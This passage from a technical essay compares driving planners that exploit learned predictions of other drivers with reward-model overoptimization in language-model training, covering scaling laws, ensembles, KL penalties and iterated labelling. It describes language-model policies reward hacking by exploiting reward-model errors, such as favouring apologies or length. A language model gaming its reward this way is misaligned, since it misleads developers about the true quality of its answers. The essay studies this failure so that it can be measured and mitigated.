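The planner can therefore compare 1,200 plans using only five predictions. Distelzweig and colleagues justify this by arguing that drivers respond mainly to the intention behind a path rather than its exact details, so a small adjustment to the path shouldn't change their response.

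A large adjustment to an anchor plan might make the predicted human response wrong. Suppose the anchor merges immediately and the model predicts that the driver behind will brake. If the planner delayed the merge by two seconds, it would still rely on the driver opening a gap, although the driver would have had no reason to do so. The distance penalty is meant to prevent this by acting as a trust region, which limits how far an optimizer may move from plans for which its model is thought reliable. The limit is soft here, because the planner can move further if the driving score rises by enough.

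To test the trust region, Distelzweig and colleagues removed it and ran the planner on a varied set of difficult simulated scenes and on 30 simulated lane changes. Progress on the difficult scenes rose by 4.0 points, but time-to-collision compliance, which checks that the car isn't about to hit something, fell by 6.3 points on those scenes and by 6.7 points on the lane changes. They write that without the trust region the search can "exploit the predicted scene more aggressively". When they raised the penalty to five times its normal strength, the car lost 2.5 points of progress on the difficult scenes and became no safer.

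This is unusually direct evidence of model exploitation, because the prediction model and the search stayed the same and only the permitted distance changed. The samples are small, though, and on the lane changes 6.7 points is two scenes out of 30.

The number of anchors also affected safety. Increasing it from one to five gave the planner more manoeuvres to choose from and improved its scores considerably. On the difficult scenes, adding anchors beyond five brought slightly more progress but also more at-fault collisions. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, but some of the extra manoeuvres may just have been riskier.

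The full planner scored 85.3 on the difficult scenes and 89.1 on the lane changes, compared with 83.0 and 84.5 for the best earlier planner listed for those sets. But on a set of 80 unusual scenes, the full planner scored 58.3, behind two others, the better of which scored 70.9. All these scores come from simulated traffic, so they don't establish how real drivers would respond.

The planner switches off the trust-region penalty for any anchor that the model predicts will end in a collision. This gives the search room to find a way out, but the search then scores the escape against other drivers' responses to a plan that the car has abandoned.

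The other gap is that the anchors don't have to resemble recorded driving. The trust region makes the final plan match the prediction, but the prediction may be wrong. The model lets each vehicle respond only to what the car has already done, but it can still overestimate how much other vehicles will yield when the anchor is a merge, as in the junction example. Every plan close to that anchor is then based on the same error.

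### What staying close gives up

A planner that stays near familiar plans can still influence other drivers if one of those plans already does. Distelzweig and colleagues tested this by replacing the planner's predictions with ones that ignored the car's plan. On the lane changes, the car lost 6.1 points of progress and its safety scores stayed the same, so the original planner had evidently benefited from predicting that others would make room. On the difficult scenes, the replacement made almost no difference, probably because few of them depended on how others responded to the car.

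Such a planner gives up the chance to find new ways of influencing people, as the 2016 planner did when it backed up at an intersection. All the newer planner's anchors go forward along a lane, so small adjustments would be unlikely to produce that manoeuvre. A planner rewarded for predictability would avoid it because people seldom back up at intersections. Many passengers might consider the loss of this manoeuvre an advantage.

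A penalty on unusual plans also lowers the scores of real and false opportunities alike. In the first worked example, a merge scored +4.5 points when the model estimated a 95% chance that the driver would yield. Suppose the planner subtracts 5 points because the merge is unusual, so the car waits. If the estimate is noise, waiting avoids an average loss of 12 points, but if the driver really does yield 95% of the time, it gives up an average gain of 4.5. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends on how the car moves, not on how the driver would respond.

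A planner can sometimes achieve more by behaving predictably than by trying to influence others. Chiva Gil and colleagues also simulated merges between robot cars that all used the same prediction model. Without the predictability penalty, 73.3% of the merges ended in deadlock because each car predicted that the other would go and held back. With the penalty there were no deadlocks, and the average distance covered rose from 46.9 to at least 69.9 metres. The merging car consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do. This worked because the cars shared a convention, and it might work less smoothly with a human driver who has different expectations.

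Staying close to earlier plans also limits what a planner can learn, as happened to the black-box planner that never tried merging in front. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by changing the plan gradually over a series of episodes. The car begins with a very cautious plan, measures how people respond, moves a little closer to them and measures again. It must leave extra room in proportion to the size of each change, but it can end up far from its first plan without relying on old measurements alone.

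Gradual steps work less well with a driver who yields only once the car has clearly committed to merging, because smaller movements never trigger the response the planner needs to measure. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest adjusting the trust region to how strongly the predicted responses depend on the car's plan. That would limit the car to smaller steps wherever the model predicts that a small movement could change what a driver does. It would not help where the model has missed that possibility.

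## The same failure in language models trained against a reward model

Distelzweig and colleagues tested only three trust region settings, too few to plot how results change as a planner moves away from the plans its predictions were made for. Language model researchers have measured that whole curve, using a learned model of what people value rather than what they will do.

To build such a model, developers ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. They then train a reward model on these comparisons to give each answer a score. If answers A and B score `r_A` and `r_B`, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

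`P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))`,

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Next, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which researchers call the policy, towards answers that score highly.

People compare only a small share of the possible answers, and the reward model has to score the rest. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score answers containing apologies highly. A policy trained against it can raise its score by apologizing more, whether or not anyone wants an apology. Overoptimization means optimizing a learned stand-in like this reward model past the point where performance on the real goal stops improving.

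### A large model in place of people

Tracking overoptimization with human judges would be expensive, because every measurement needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

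Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest, much as a car's planner compares candidate plans when it chooses what to do. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, as it did for the agents in the cooking game. For both methods, they measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the starting one by the KL divergence between the two. For best-of-n sampling, this is `log n − (n − 1)/n`.

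With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

`best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)`

`reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)`.

The coefficient α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different ones, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

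As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, and suppose the learned score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. (Gao and colleagues found that the learned score was only roughly a straight line.)

| Answers sampled | d | Learned score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| about 148 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |

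True reward peaks at 148 samples. A developer who watched only the learned score would keep going to 22,000 samples and end up with answers no better than the best of six.

The two formulas need separate coefficients. The reinforcement-learning formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so the same α and β would put its peak at a d of about 20. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against the learned score.

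### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of learned score then brings, on average,

`variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)`

points of true reward. This is the fraction that Smith and Winkler use to shrink estimates and correct for the optimizer's curse. If the two variances are equal, every extra point of score is worth half a point. That is disappointing, but the true reward still keeps rising.

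Gao and colleagues suspect distribution shift because the true reward fell in the experiment. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps. In this explanation, noise lowers α and distribution shift accounts for most of β.

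Larger reward models had a smaller β with both methods, so the true reward peaked higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement that four passes over the same comparisons did not. The size of the policy mattered less. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between learned and true reward was also similar, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

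Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

`√(the smaller of log M and K)`.

To use its data fully without overoptimizing, a developer should therefore increase K in proportion to log M, which grows slowly. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

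They tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the test could not distinguish between them. It did rule out steady growth with M, which explained only 57.1%. They have not tested the formula on human labels or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

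*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the true reward rises and then falls in reinforcement learning, in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and in selection among finished answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern "inevitable" for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. Whether the fall occurs must depend on the kind of error, since the true reward never falls when the error is independent normal noise.

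### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them should score lower with the others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of training on general text than when they differed only in the final stage. Some failures remained because every member made the same error.

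Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding members stops helping. If each of J models has error variance σ² and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

`σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)`.

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5σ². Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the error they share. If all five score apologies too high, they all give an apologetic answer a high score, and their agreement looks like evidence that the answer is good. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish an error shared by every model from real quality, so finding it requires outside evidence.

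In another test, five models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems and missed an available correct answer for another 27%. The 10% was 2.8 percentage points higher than the result with a single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the answers the language model wrote were correct, so the benefit may be larger or smaller with a stronger language model.

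### Penalizing distance from the starting policy

Developers usually keep the policy near its starting point by maximizing

`learned reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy`.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. Policies trained against a reward model trained to be pessimistic did better without the penalty, presumably because that reward model no longer overrated unfamiliar answers.

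Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping training early. Policies at the same KL divergence had the same true reward with or without it, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings. The two findings are compatible because stopping early helps when training would otherwise run past the peak in true reward, even though it doesn't raise that peak.

The penalty also limits only how much a policy changes, not the direction of the change, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can make the penalty completely ineffective if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

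Suppose that, before training, a language model gives a particular answer one time in a million. The answer is ordinary, but the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. If training makes the model give this answer 1% of the time, its average score rises by 10 points, but its answers are no better. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08, compared with about 1 for picking the best of six answers, so the penalty is small. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, in which case a suitable penalty works, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

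How well a penalty works also depends on the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that if that policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the new policy poor, and a weak one lets it exploit the reward model's errors. One way around this is to move the penalty's reference point to a more recent policy during training. By the usual theory, k such resets should give the same policy as a single stage with a penalty k times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that resets led to a significantly higher true reward, which suggests that the result depends on the steps taken during training as well as on how far the policy moves from its starting point.

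### Collecting fresh labels

When a policy moves beyond the reward model's training data, developers can ask people to compare its latest answers and then retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total reward is

`k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k`.

The last term is the gain from fresh labels. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Because α does not change, fresh labels would not recover what the policy loses to noise.

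Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a large reward model standing in for people. After one round, the true reward collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved far enough, but after four it stayed positive at the same distances. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Most methods stopped improving much after three rounds, and none eliminated overoptimization.

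Restarting the policy from its original version in each round gave the best results. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model. This is a reason for caution about Gao's formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last. However, it doesn't test the formula directly, because Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 training steps in every round instead of dividing a fixed distance into short stages.

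A classifier used to provide rewards can become outdated in the same way. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains language models to imitate people using a chatbot, and rewards them for fooling a classifier trained to distinguish simulated users from real ones. When the classifier was trained only once, the simulated users could become easier to distinguish from real people. Retraining the classifier as the language models trained prevented this.

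### Training against a simulated user

In all the work on reward models so far, the errors were about which answers are good. A language model can also train against a model of what people will do next, which is much closer to the driving problem. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in conversations of up to five turns with simulated users. They changed only the simulated user, keeping the starting assistant and the scoring the same, so any difference in the results came from the model of human behaviour.

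One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Such models tend to be more cooperative and write clearer messages than real people. Another was the same model after further training on messages people sent to chatbots. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants.

| Comparison | Preferred in |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-played user, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
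| Trained with the user model fitted to real messages, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the fitted user model, against trained with the role-played user | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-played user earned higher rewards in training, but people liked it no better than the assistant it started from. This closely resembles the contrast between self-play and imitation in the cooking game. Using a larger language model to play the user didn't help, though using a larger fitted model did. If the role-played user is wrong about how people behave, making the language model more capable evidently doesn't correct the error.

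Testing with a different simulated user exposed the problem before any person was involved. The assistant trained with the role-played user did much worse when Suh and colleagues paired it with the fitted one. This test worked, while the one with the held-out model in the cooking game did not, perhaps because the two simulated users were built with different methods.

### What carries over to driving

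The main parts of the two problems correspond closely.

| Language-model training | Driving | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Human-response model | Overrates some of the options that the optimizer can choose |
| KL penalty | Trust region | Limits how far the optimizer moves, whatever the direction |
| Fresh labels | New interaction data | Covers what the optimizer does now |

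*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimization will find, as well as on the labelled data. Applied to a car, this advice means checking the response model's predictions on the merges the planner chose.

The warning about correlation also applies to language models. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers, which are both longer and better. A reward model may learn to reward length, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. The recorded link between merging and yielding in the junction example misleads a planner in the same way.

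The result on ensembles should also apply to driver models, because it follows from correlated errors. Five driver models trained on the same recordings could all overestimate how likely drivers are to yield, so their agreement would not be evidence that a merge is safe.

The scaling laws don't transfer to driving because their coefficients come from particular language models and reward models. An engineer can't use them to calculate how many merges a planner may safely compare. The general shape might still appear in driving. Distelzweig and colleagues saw more collisions with more anchors, which hints at it, but they tested too few settings, on only one set of scenes, to establish a curve.

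Even a well-measured curve would be a poor guide to when a car should stop searching, because it tracks average reward. Suppose a planner's merges gain 10 points when they succeed and lose 100 when they fail, and 1% of them fail. The average is 8.9 points. A longer search finds merges that gain 12 points but fail 2% of the time, which raises the average to 9.76. By that measure the planner has not yet overoptimized, although its merges now fail twice as often.

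A KL penalty has the same weakness in driving. A language model that gives a strange answer 1% of the time is a nuisance, and its developers can usually discard it before release. A driving policy that makes an unsafe merge 1% of the time could have an equally small KL divergence from ordinary driving. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends limiting how much a system changes the situations it gets into, not only how much it changes its actions. This did better in the paper's tests, which included a traffic simulation. It suits driving because a small change of action can lead to very different traffic. But to apply it to a merge, the planner has to predict that traffic, and its prediction again depends on the human-response model.

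### What a car finds out that a reward model does not

A car's sensors can record within seconds whether the other driver yielded, and the car can replan if there is still room. A policy in training gets no such correction. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the policy was updated thousands of times between one set of labels and the next, while the reward model kept scoring its answers in the same way.

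Fresh labels can also be wrong about what people want, because people may prefer an answer that only appears good. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves this problem out. It is easier to establish whether a driver braked, but a car's planner still needs a reward, which can also be wrong. In the traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the automated cars' reward was the average speed of traffic, and the real goal was shorter journeys. Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds went with shorter journeys. When the researchers optimized speed, journeys became longer than at the start. Better predictions of other drivers would not have corrected that reward.

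Old data stays useful longer in language-model training than in driving. If someone prefers one answer to another, that comparison usually still holds after the policy has changed, which helps explain why pooling every round of labels worked best. A record of a driver making room for last year's software is less reliable, because drivers adapt to the car and may since have learned to close the gap. Pooling all the driving records could therefore bring back the overestimate that the newest records had corrected.
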